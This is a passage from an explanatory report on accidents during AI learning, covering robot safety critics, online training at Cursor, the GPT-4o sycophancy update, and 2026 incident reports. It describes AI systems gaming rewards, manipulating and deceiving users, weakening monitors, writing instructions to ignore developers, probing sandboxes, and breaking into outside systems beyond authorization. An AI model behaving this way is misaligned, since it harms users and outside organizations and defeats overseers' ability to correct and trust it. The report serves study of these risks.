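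ShieldVLA tries to recognize such situations. It assigns each state a value, given here without a discount for the distant future:

**V(state) = the highest, over all policies, of the lowest future safety margin**

The margin is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it has broken a limit. V is negative when every way of continuing leads to a violation, and zero or more otherwise. At 8 centimeters from the glass, the current margin is still positive but V is already negative.

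Calculating this exactly would require a model of the robot and its surroundings, so Tayal and Nambi train a network, called a safety critic, to estimate it from images. They have an existing vision-language model rate each frame on factors such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and the room to maneuver. They then calibrate the ratings using one label per attempt, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

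Where the critic estimates that the robot can stay safe, training uses only the task reward. Elsewhere, training only pushes the policy toward safer actions. A Lagrangian penalty, by contrast, trades off safety against reward everywhere. The finished policy runs without a safety filter.

Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA reduced safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. All five test environments were simulated, and one used a small controller instead of a full VLA policy. Their detailed results match the gain in success but not the reduction in cost, since the five reductions average 47% and comparing total costs gives 55%. The reductions ranged from 21% in household navigation to 74% for an arm reaching past an obstacle. With ShieldVLA, only 32% to 68% of episodes reached the goal without a violation.

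A further test on a simulated wheeled robot helps explain the gain. SafeVLA had an average cost of 14.6 and a success rate of 34%. Using the new critic as an ordinary penalty reduced the cost to 7.8, but success stayed about the same, at 33%. Using the critic to switch between reward and recovery reduced the cost slightly further, to 6.9, and raised success to 54%. So the critic's better estimate of danger probably accounts for most of the safety gain, and the switching for most of the gain in success.

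The critic needs experience near the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states, and Tayal and Nambi say this is difficult to ensure when unsafe events are very rare. A simulated robot can cross that boundary as often as necessary, but each crossing by a real robot risks a collision. Tayal and Nambi name testing on physical robots as a next step.

### How much pretraining reduces damage

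None of these comparisons isolates the effect of pretraining, because the competing methods in the *SafeDojo* and ShieldVLA tests all started from pretrained policies. A direct test would train one robot from a pretrained policy and another from scratch, under the same limits on speed and force, and count each robot's collisions until it reached the same level of skill.

The indirect evidence is that pretrained robots can learn difficult tasks in a few hundred attempts. But that can still involve a lot of movement, since 300 attempts of 200 seconds each, at 50 commands a second, add up to 3 million commands. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* trained a simulated air hockey robot by ordinary reinforcement learning for 3 million steps. The tasks and steps differ too much for a fair comparison, but a small number of attempts doesn't by itself mean few opportunities for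 accidents.

A pretrained robot's movements are probably much less dangerous than random ones, but not reliably safe. The arm running π0 kept hitting the table after 300 demonstrations, and the imitation-only policy in the *SafeDojo* tests collided in about a third of simulated episodes. Those tests deliberately put obstacles in the way, so the rate in ordinary practice may be lower.

Success rates are a poor substitute for collision counts. In Amin and colleagues' box assembly task, most failures were timeouts, which do no damage. In WoVR's trials on real arms, the robot touched the obstacle in two-thirds of its successful attempts. The robot trained with FORCE went from failing half its attempts to failing almost none, but its collisions could have fallen by more or less than its failures.

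There is even less evidence about damage. Amin and colleagues evaluated their robots by success rate and tasks completed per hour. They thank technicians for "robot maintenance and repair", so the robots evidently needed some, but neither measure reflects it. Tölle and colleagues recorded whether the arm hit things, and *SafeDojo* recorded contact with the box, but a record that contact occurred or a limit was broken doesn't show what damage the impact did.

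The remote-controlled race car test described earlier is still the clearest measurement of safety during learning on a real machine. But the car did not start from a VLA policy, and it had a cautious policy to fall back on, so the test doesn't show how safely a robot would learn from a pretrained policy without a fallback.

Practice inside a video model is a more certain way to reduce accidents, because the robot can't hit anything while it learns. Pretraining also helps here by supplying a video generator that researchers can adapt with a modest amount of data. But the risk returns when the policy moves to a real arm, as the contacts in WoVR show.

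### What keeps accidents small, and what changes in homes

The energy of an impact rises with the square of speed. A 4-kilogram part moving at 0.25 meters per second carries 0.125 joules, and at 1 meter per second it carries 2 joules, 16 times as much. A controller can cap speed and force regardless of the policy's output, even when the robot doesn't detect a danger.

Practice tends to push robots toward such caps. FORCE reduced the average number of steps per task from 115.2 to 38.9. If the robot had followed the same path with steps of the same duration, its average speed would have nearly tripled and the energy of an impact would have risen almost ninefold. The actual increases were probably smaller, because the robot also stopped hesitating and repeating movements.

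Supervision works best against mistakes that develop slowly. If a person takes half a second to react, an arm moving at 0.5 meters per second travels 25 centimeters before the person can intervene. A person can usually react in time to rescue a badly folded box, but often too late to prevent a collision. The tasks in these experiments also limited the harm. The robots mostly handled clothes, cardboard, fruit and blocks, and the arms that handled them were stationary.

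Several of these protections are missing in a home. Children and pets can enter the robot's path, nobody has drawn boxes around the furniture, and an operator may not be watching. Tölle and colleagues point out that even collecting demonstrations with people or animals near a powerful robot could be too dangerous. Caps on speed and force still apply, but a cap low enough to protect a small child may make the robot too slow or weak for some of the work its owner bought it for.

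Changes in appearance can also weaken learned safety. When Tayal and Nambi changed the lighting for the simulated wheeled robot, SafeVLA's average cost rose from 14.6 to 22.7, while its success rate fell only from 34% to 30%. Most of the added cost therefore probably came from episodes that were already going badly. ShieldVLA was less affected, but its cost still rose from 6.9 to 10.7 when both lighting and colors changed.

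Amin and colleagues' robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. This is good evidence that it can do useful work outside the laboratory, but two hours is too short to reveal rare accidents. A robot that caused one serious accident per 1,000 hours on average would have about a 99.8% chance of finishing a two-hour session without one.

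## Learning from deployment

A robot that practices in a home can break its owner's belongings, and software agents that learn from their users carry a similar risk. A sandbox confines most training mistakes to copies, but when a developer trains on live use, each trial involves a real user's machine, codebase or conversation. Suppose a coding agent deletes a folder it mistook for clutter, and the user complains. The developer can use the complaint as a low reward to make such deletions less likely, but the user has already lost the folder.

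Agents learn from deployment in three main ways:

1. Online training: the developer collects users' reactions to the current model, updates its weights, releases the new version within hours and repeats the cycle.
2. Periodic retraining: the developer stores users' reactions and later uses them, with other data, to train a version that it releases weeks or months afterward.
3. Self-modification: the agent saves lessons, tools or procedures and uses them in later tasks, usually without any change to its weights.

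Many agents keep some information between turns without updating themselves. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, calls these agents "stateful" and reserves "self-evolving" for agents that update themselves as they run. When an agent updates itself, a trial can affect its next task before anyone has looked at what it learned.

### Online training at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor with two models that learn from live use. The simpler one, Tab, predicts the user's next edit and suggests it, and the user accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

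Tab has to learn when to stay silent as well as what to suggest. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it has an expected reward of

**0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25**

The expected reward is +0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance, so the model maximizes its reward by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

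Policy-gradient training needs samples from the current policy, so after each update Cursor has to send the new version to users and record which suggestions they accept. One step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted about 1% more in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the benefit came from leaving out unwanted suggestions.

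Exploration does little harm here because a bad suggestion changes no code unless the user accepts it. But the user may accept code with a hidden flaw, and the suggestion is then rewarded as a success.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has more reach, since it edits files and runs terminal commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described its online training in March 2026. They train on live use because a simulated computer can closely resemble a real one, but a simulated user is much less faithful. Each cycle has four steps:

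1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
2. Training adjusts the model's weights.
3. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, to look for significant losses in performance.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor measured the gains with an A/B test, which compares groups of users given different versions. Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These are modest improvements in usefulness. The company gives no figures for harm, such as lost files or new security flaws.

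### Two reward hacks in a live product

Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Composer began to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Training probably made valid calls that led to failure less likely but didn't penalize invalid ones, so the invalid ones became relatively more likely. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

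The other hack was harder to distinguish from good behavior. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward never shifted back toward favoring edits, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

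Jackson and colleagues think live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work isn't done. They say this holds only if the reward truly captures what users want. Both of the hacks they describe made the agent visibly less useful. A hack that pleased users while harming them would produce no complaints. For example, a security flaw that nobody notices stays in the codebase and improves the metric for lasting edits.

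An A/B test may share this weakness. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to an open version of Cursor-style training, has developers update the model on users' accept and reject decisions, then run an A/B test to see whether the acceptance rate improved. The test measures what training rewarded, so it can't detect a model that has learned to get users to accept bad code.

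### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already encountered this problem with a slower form of deployment learning. In April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as new uses of memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not report a test of each change alone, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

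OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. Both the A/B test and the new reward could miss sycophancy because they relied on what users liked at the time.

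OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the sycophantic model for as long as five days.

A badly chosen mix of rewards explains this episode better than exploration does. Still, the release was a trial with an uncertain result, and OpenAI discovered the problem only by seeing how it affected real users. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI still considers ratings often useful,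 since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Training on user feedback had produced more extreme results in an experiment published five months before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the updated model again after each round of training.

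In one set of conversations, the model tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether the user should travel. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted encouragement. The method started from a safety-trained policy and explored only through ordinary random sampling, yet harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds.

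In the next experiment, most of the simulated therapy users gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions, encouraged their harmful plans, and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. In a product with a million users, 2% would be 20,000 people. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

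Two remedies had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added safety examples to the training data, in some cases until they made up 75% of it. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data generally worked better. In the booking task, however, the model trained on the filtered data stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

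The researchers simulated these users rather than deploy the model to real people, partly for ethical reasons, and they admit that some of the scenarios are unrealistic. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback misled real evaluators in lower-stakes tasks. Composer's hacks add evidence from a live product, but they were milder, because Composer avoided bad ratings without any reported attempt to deceive or exploit users.

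### Agents that rewrite their memory and tools

An agent can also learn bad habits without its weights being trained. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent that stored each interaction and the customer's rating in memory. Every ten rounds, they tested it on ten queries. Its behavior remained stable until round 60, when its rate of unsafe responses jumped. They found in the logs that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

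As in the first row of the earlier test for exploration accidents, an uncertain attempt earned a reward and then became more frequent. Memory made this happen much faster than online training probably would have. Cursor needs large batches because individual reactions are noisy, so a single odd rating has little effect on the average, while an agent with a memory can turn one lucky result into a rule. But this was one simulated run with one model, so it doesn't show how often such changes occur.

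Shao and colleagues found similar problems when agents made their own tools. In 25 test cases, an agent first did a harmless task, such as extracting files from an archive, and could save the program it wrote as a tool. It then faced a riskier version of the task, such as an archive built to overwrite a system file. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases. Sometimes the agent skipped a necessary check even though the saved tool was sound. Other times the tool itself was flawed, and such a flaw can cause the same mistake in every later task that uses the tool.

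Memories of useful work can also make an agent refuse fewer harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent solve ordinary software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but 54.4% with the strategies in its context. Telling it to treat memories as references and make its own decision raised refusals to only 66.9%.

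A later and broader study, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found the same tendency in seven models. Agents collected memories only from harmless tasks and then received harmful tasks. To check whether longer prompts were the real cause, the study replaced the memories with extra standing instructions of the same length. The table shows how often five of the models carried out harmful requests in a web browser.

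| Model | No memories | With memories | Longer instructions, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories therefore explains most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues think agents learn from such memories how to carry on with a task but rarely when to stop. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe, and none returned to its original level of safety as it gained experience. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

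These refusal tests measure whether agents obey harmful requests, and neither study counted accidents on ordinary tasks. The results suggest that experience makes agents more willing to act, which could increase accidents.

### Learning to be careful

Experience can also teach an agent to avoid danger. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an agent receives a signal that indicates only whether something was dangerous. It reflects on these signals between attempts and writes safety rules for itself. Two models reached perfect safety on five text scenarios by the second round.

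That method needs a source for the danger signal. *Echo* (2026), which describes a way to learn from users' corrections, points out that an agent in an open environment can't automatically judge whether its action met the true goal. *Synergy* (2026) has a second agent infer the reward from what the user says next, and makes smaller updates when that inference is uncertain. This should limit the effect of an ambiguous reaction, but it wouldn't have helped much with the refund, where the customer's high rating was clear.

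Agents can also forget lessons they have learned. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that agents lose earlier skills as they update their memories, workflows, skill collections or weights. New memories can displace old ones or compete with them. The study measured skills, but a stored warning about a dangerous command could presumably be lost the same way.

One safety advantage of written memories over changes to weights is that people can read them. *Forage V2* (2026) keeps agents' lessons as documents that people and other agents can inspect, criticize and adopt selectively. An operator of the refund agent could have found and deleted the bad rule. But because other agents can read these documents too, a bad lesson can spread from one agent to many, as it did on the message board at OpenAI. Developers may also lose this advantage by moving lessons into the weights. *Experiential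 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this during training, so that the finished model can use what it learned without reflecting again.

### The case for an era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make the most ambitious case for learning from deployment. They argue that AI has nearly exhausted the human data that can still improve strong models, and that imitation alone probably can't take agents far beyond human ability. They propose that agents instead learn from the effects of their actions over months or years. For example, a health assistant could be rewarded based on a user's heart rate and sleep, and an agent that teaches Spanish could be rewarded based on exam results.

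"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that rewards should come from an action's consequences, because a person who judges the action in advance may reject a better idea. It cites AlphaProof, a mathematics system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. But that program judges every proof exactly, and a failed proof hurts nobody, whereas a health assistant's advice can't be judged exactly and can harm the user if it's wrong.

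Silver and Sutton also hope for exploration methods that find behavior "radically different from human priors". Such methods would remove much of the protection pretraining offers, since an agent that stops acting as people do also loses their habits of caution. They acknowledge that long-running autonomous agents would give people fewer chances to intervene and might be harder to interpret.

Their safety argument has three parts. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change, and could notice that it is causing distress and stop. People can gradually correct a bad reward, because the system that sets the reward also learns from their feedback. Finally, a new drug still has to be tested in the physical world, and the time such trials take may slow AI's improvement of itself.

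The first two benefits depend on honest and timely feedback. In Silver and Sutton's proposal, user satisfaction adjusts the reward, which directs the agent's learning. Williams and colleagues' model learned to influence that kind of signal, and the users it harmed rated it well. Correction works better when people notice and dislike a mistake while they can still do something about it. The third benefit hardly applies to software. Tab, for example, can complete a cycle of trial and update in under two hours.

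An online reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that future agents may resemble earlier reinforcement learning systems more than today's language models. It strongly disputes the view, which it attributes to Silver and Sutton, that making such agents obey people or care about their welfare is straightforward. Silver and Sutton do say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Their proposal is best read as a way to correct agents during use, and it doesn't explain how to make the first harmful trial unlikely.

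### Slow and irreversible harm

Developers mainly protect users by testing updates on small groups, restoring an earlier version when something goes wrong, and waiting before they release an update. All three work best when harm appears quickly and people can repair it.

A small trial group limits how many people an update can hurt, but it may be too small to reveal the harm. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 users has about a 9.5% chance of including at least one case. If the developer then releases the update to a million people, about 100 will be seriously harmed. A much larger trial would probably include a case, but someone would still have to recognize it. The problem with the GPT-4o update was present during its trial, but the developer's measurements did not detect it.

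Rolling back a model doesn't undo the effects it has already had. OpenAI could replace the sycophantic GPT-4o within about a day, but it couldn't undo an impulsive decision that a user had already made on the model's advice. Frequent updates also make rollback harder. If a developer releases a version every five hours, a harm that takes 30 days to become visible could have begun in any of 144 versions. The developer would have to find the version where it began, then discard or repeat the training that followed. If an agent modifies itself, its operator may also need to find copied memories and every tool the agent built from a bad lesson.

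Delay gives people time to inspect an update and lets training use results that take longer to appear. For example, Cursor could reward an edit only if it survived for a month without causing a fault, but the data would then come from a model up to 144 versions old. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from an older model increases the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. Less frequent updates would reduce this gap but slow improvement. Cursor will face some of this problem anyway, because it expects agents to work for hours before a user returns to judge the result.

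None of these measures protects the person on whom the agent first tries an action. If the action is irreversible, the protection has to come beforehand, and Tab's design suggests one way to provide it. An agent could propose a deletion or a payment, wait for the user to accept or reject it, and learn from the response. A rejected proposal would then supply a training example without doing any damage. This works only if users read proposals before approving them. If they approve without reading, the agent will carry out harmful actions and be rewarded for proposing them.

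## How often accidents happen and how severe they are

Testing whether exploration accidents have become rarer requires a rate, but most published figures are counts, and the companies that produced them haven't said how many rollouts or actions the counts cover. Controlled tests do give rates, but they measure finished models in situations that testers designed, often with safeguards switched off. Those rates don't show how often accidents happen during training.

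### Counts without denominators

OpenAI's own reports give the smallest count. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) summarizes six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior that OpenAI released in September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In one, a model couldn't retrieve some earnings data, so it searched public code for exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and then made the data up. In another, models uploaded data and an image to public hosting services without asking the user, to get citations or image-search results. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) describes a further OpenAI report, published on October 20, about agents that weakened an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks.

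One report can cover many events, so the seven reports may describe more than seven accidents. One report concerns a model that wrote instructions into its own summaries of its work, including directions to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested this allegation. The state also says OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about the incidents. In a statement quoted by KPBS, OpenAI neither confirms nor disputes the number, but objects that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab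 has found.

The lawsuit counts the attack on Hugging Face as one incident, although about 700 agents took part. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* counts organizations instead, reporting that OpenAI had sent notices to more than 100 of them by September 26 because its models might have affected their websites or services. One incident can affect several organizations, and several incidents can affect the same one, so these figures can't be added or compared.

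The largest count comes from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report that companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026), a Russian account of the report, stresses that most of the known episodes did no real damage. Many came from tests designed to provoke misbehavior, which the companies run hundreds of thousands of times or more.

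Those descriptions fit almost any rate. The rate would be about 2% if there were 20,000 incidents in 900,000 runs, and 45% if there were 90,000 in 200,000. Neither figure would be quite right, because some of the incidents came from ordinary use, which involved a separate and unknown number of runs.

Databases built from news reports have a different problem because their totals can include controversies as well as harms. For example, OECD's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Raises Concerns Over Academic Integrity and Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, is partly about an allegation that GPT-6 Astra gave too little credit to earlier mathematical research.

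### What AISI measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published rates for two sets of tests. In the first, the cybersecurity challenge described earlier, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). AISI's *Incident Report* gives enough detail to break this rate down by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
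| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The runs were not independent, so the table overstates the amount of evidence. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. A standard 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is about 4% to 15%, but it assumes independent runs, so the real uncertainty is larger.

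AISI's setup also made the behavior more likely. AISI had opened internet access and switched off the filters that block cyberattacks, and it hadn't told the agents what they could do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But AISI says the mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, because in other runs an agent acted the same way even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

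The second set of tests took place in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often three OpenAI models, with their cyber filters off, completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of the task. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. GPT-5.5 never completed one, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 29.2%. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

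Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked, so a developer who counted requests for permission would have rated Astra the most careful of the three.

These rates rise with each model, contrary to the idea that accidents become rarer. But they count only completed attacks, so a model that tries and fails scores the same as one that never tries, and some of the increase may come from greater skill. AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often in general, which suggests that skill doesn't explain the whole increase.

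### Why the rate depends on the test

OpenAI's testing ranks the same two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorized actions in realistic browsing and office settings.

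Both sets of results could be accurate. OpenAI released Astra after the Hugging Face attack and had good reason to train it against that kind of behavior, so Astra might improve greatly on a test resembling the attack but still misbehave in a different situation. Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that a full assessment also requires finding failures that earlier models have not shown, which AISI calls an unsolved technical problem.

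Results for a single model can vary just as widely between tests. According to the Russian account, Claude Opus 5.5, tested without its usual safeguards, tried to leave its sandbox or change the sandbox's settings in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic rated every case low-severity because the model crossed a weak boundary, changed nothing, stopped and reported what it had done. In another simulation, Anthropic gave the model what looked like credentials for a public software registry, and the model took potentially harmful actions in about half the runs.

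How rare a behavior seems also depends on whether it is counted per response or per task. As noted earlier, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of its responses. If the true rate were 0.01% and each response were independent, a task of 1,000 responses would have about a 9.5% chance of including at least one attempt.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, which AISI considers the main limitation of its simulation. In a third of cases in Anthropic's registry test, the model suspected that it was being tested. Suspicion could make a model more careful, or it could make an attack seem harmless because the model believes nothing is real, so testers can't tell whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

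One comparison, from simulated coding work, grades misbehavior by severity. OpenAI flagged more serious misbehavior about half as often in Astra as in Sol, and milder misbehavior about equally often in both. If simulated work is a good guide to real use, Astra, the newer model, misbehaves about as often as Sol but less seriously, which is almost the opposite of "rarer but worse".

### What product safeguards change

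Users of finished products rarely get the model in the form that AISI tests. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software can cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, which suggests that test rates greatly overstate the danger in ordinary use. AISI also reported no clear sign of similar behavior outside testing.

The factor alone isn't enough to calculate the remaining rate, since a hundredfold reduction turns 50% into 0.5% and 1% into 0.01%. At 0.5%, a million tasks of the kind OpenAI tested would still produce about 5,000 attempts to compromise something. The number in actual use should be much smaller, because few customers set such tasks. Applying the factor to AISI's 29.2% is also unsafe, because OpenAI measured the factor in a different test and the word "can" describes a reduction that is possible under some conditions,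 not an average.

For exploration accidents, the larger limitation is that the safeguards operate only in production. Reinforcement learning happens before a model becomes a product, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without the production setup. So the reduction protects customers far more than it protects organizations that a research agent might reach by accident.

### Breaches during outside tests

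Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed in 2026 that a model had entered real computer systems without authorization during testing. According to Tom's Guide, all three traced the problem to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three organizations, according to Help Net Security. In Meta's case, the model exploited a flaw in an outside service and changed another company's internal systems. Meta has not named the company or described the changes.

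OpenAI had a similar accident through Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, and had given the fictional target an invented name that happened to match a real domain. But the environment was online, and a model broke into the real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. The model then used credentials it had found to operate the site. OpenAI says Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data.

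ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to its report that misconfigurations at Irregular, a contractor, led to incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Because one contractor's mistakes contributed to all of them, the three developers' disclosures are weaker evidence of a general trend than unrelated incidents would be. They do show that models from different companies will attack a real system when they mistake it for a legitimate target.

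### A scale for severity

The table below shows a proposed scale. Reach is who the accident affects. Time to detection is measured until those people know about the accident, because they can't respond before then.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One user or the developer's own systems | One outside organization | Several organizations or the public |
| Reversibility | Staff can undo everything | Some effects remain, such as copied data | Injury, death or unrecoverable loss |
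| Cost of repair | Up to a day of work | Days or weeks | Months |
| Time to detection | Up to a day | Up to a month | More than a month |

The levels shouldn't be added together, because a death discovered immediately is worse than a spam message discovered after three months. The next table applies the scale to cases from 2026. A dash means the accounts named here don't give enough detail to choose a level.

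| Case | Reach | Reversibility | Cost of repair | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to a website about unsolved murders | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Supply-chain attempt in AISI's live test | 2 | 1 | — | 2 |
| Meta's test breach | 2 | — | — | — |
| Google's test breach | At least 2 | — | — | — |
| Anthropic's test breaches | 3 | — | — | — |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 2 | 2 | — | 3 |
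| Hugging Face attack | 3 | 2 | — | 2 |

*Profitable Panic*, a commentary that considers such stories overblown, describes the first case. In July, an Anthropic model interacting with randomly chosen websites submitted a made-up claim to have information about a murder in Philadelphia. The claim did almost no harm, but only because someone else's spam filter caught it. If it had reached an investigator, it might have hurt an innocent person. Anthropic found the incident on September 28 and told the police on October 7.

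Outsiders also limited the harm in AISI's live test. The agent used several invented identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. Another person suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. A severity scale based on results would score an attack that never had a chance the same as one that a single attentive person stopped, so near misses need a separate record of what the agent attempted.

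The Medicare case involved less activity but a longer delay. An OpenAI agent broke into a government statistics portal and opened non-public files, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian government. By contrast, Hugging Face detected and shut down the attack on its systems days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests, according to KQED. An organization without Hugging Face's expertise might not have noticed the attack.

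Some accidents affect many people slightly. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, said OpenAI's agents had changed the settings of a citation tool and sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of its Wikidata database in May. Wikimedia found no changes to public content. The sycophantic GPT-4o update probably affected more people than any case in the table, because it reached the model's ordinary users for up to five days.

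None of the cases is known to have reached level 3 for reversibility. The California lawsuit could change that. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the suit alleges unauthorized access to foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, and nobody can make copied medical records private again. In October, an Axios article that appears as Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026) still treated the first significant real-world harm from unsafe AI as a future event. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

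The most severe recorded accidents have therefore become more severe. Agents now break into outside organizations, which the simulated robots in Safety Gym could not do and an agent typing at random would almost never manage. It is unknown whether average severity has risen, because hardly anyone publishes the counts of minor accidents needed to calculate it.

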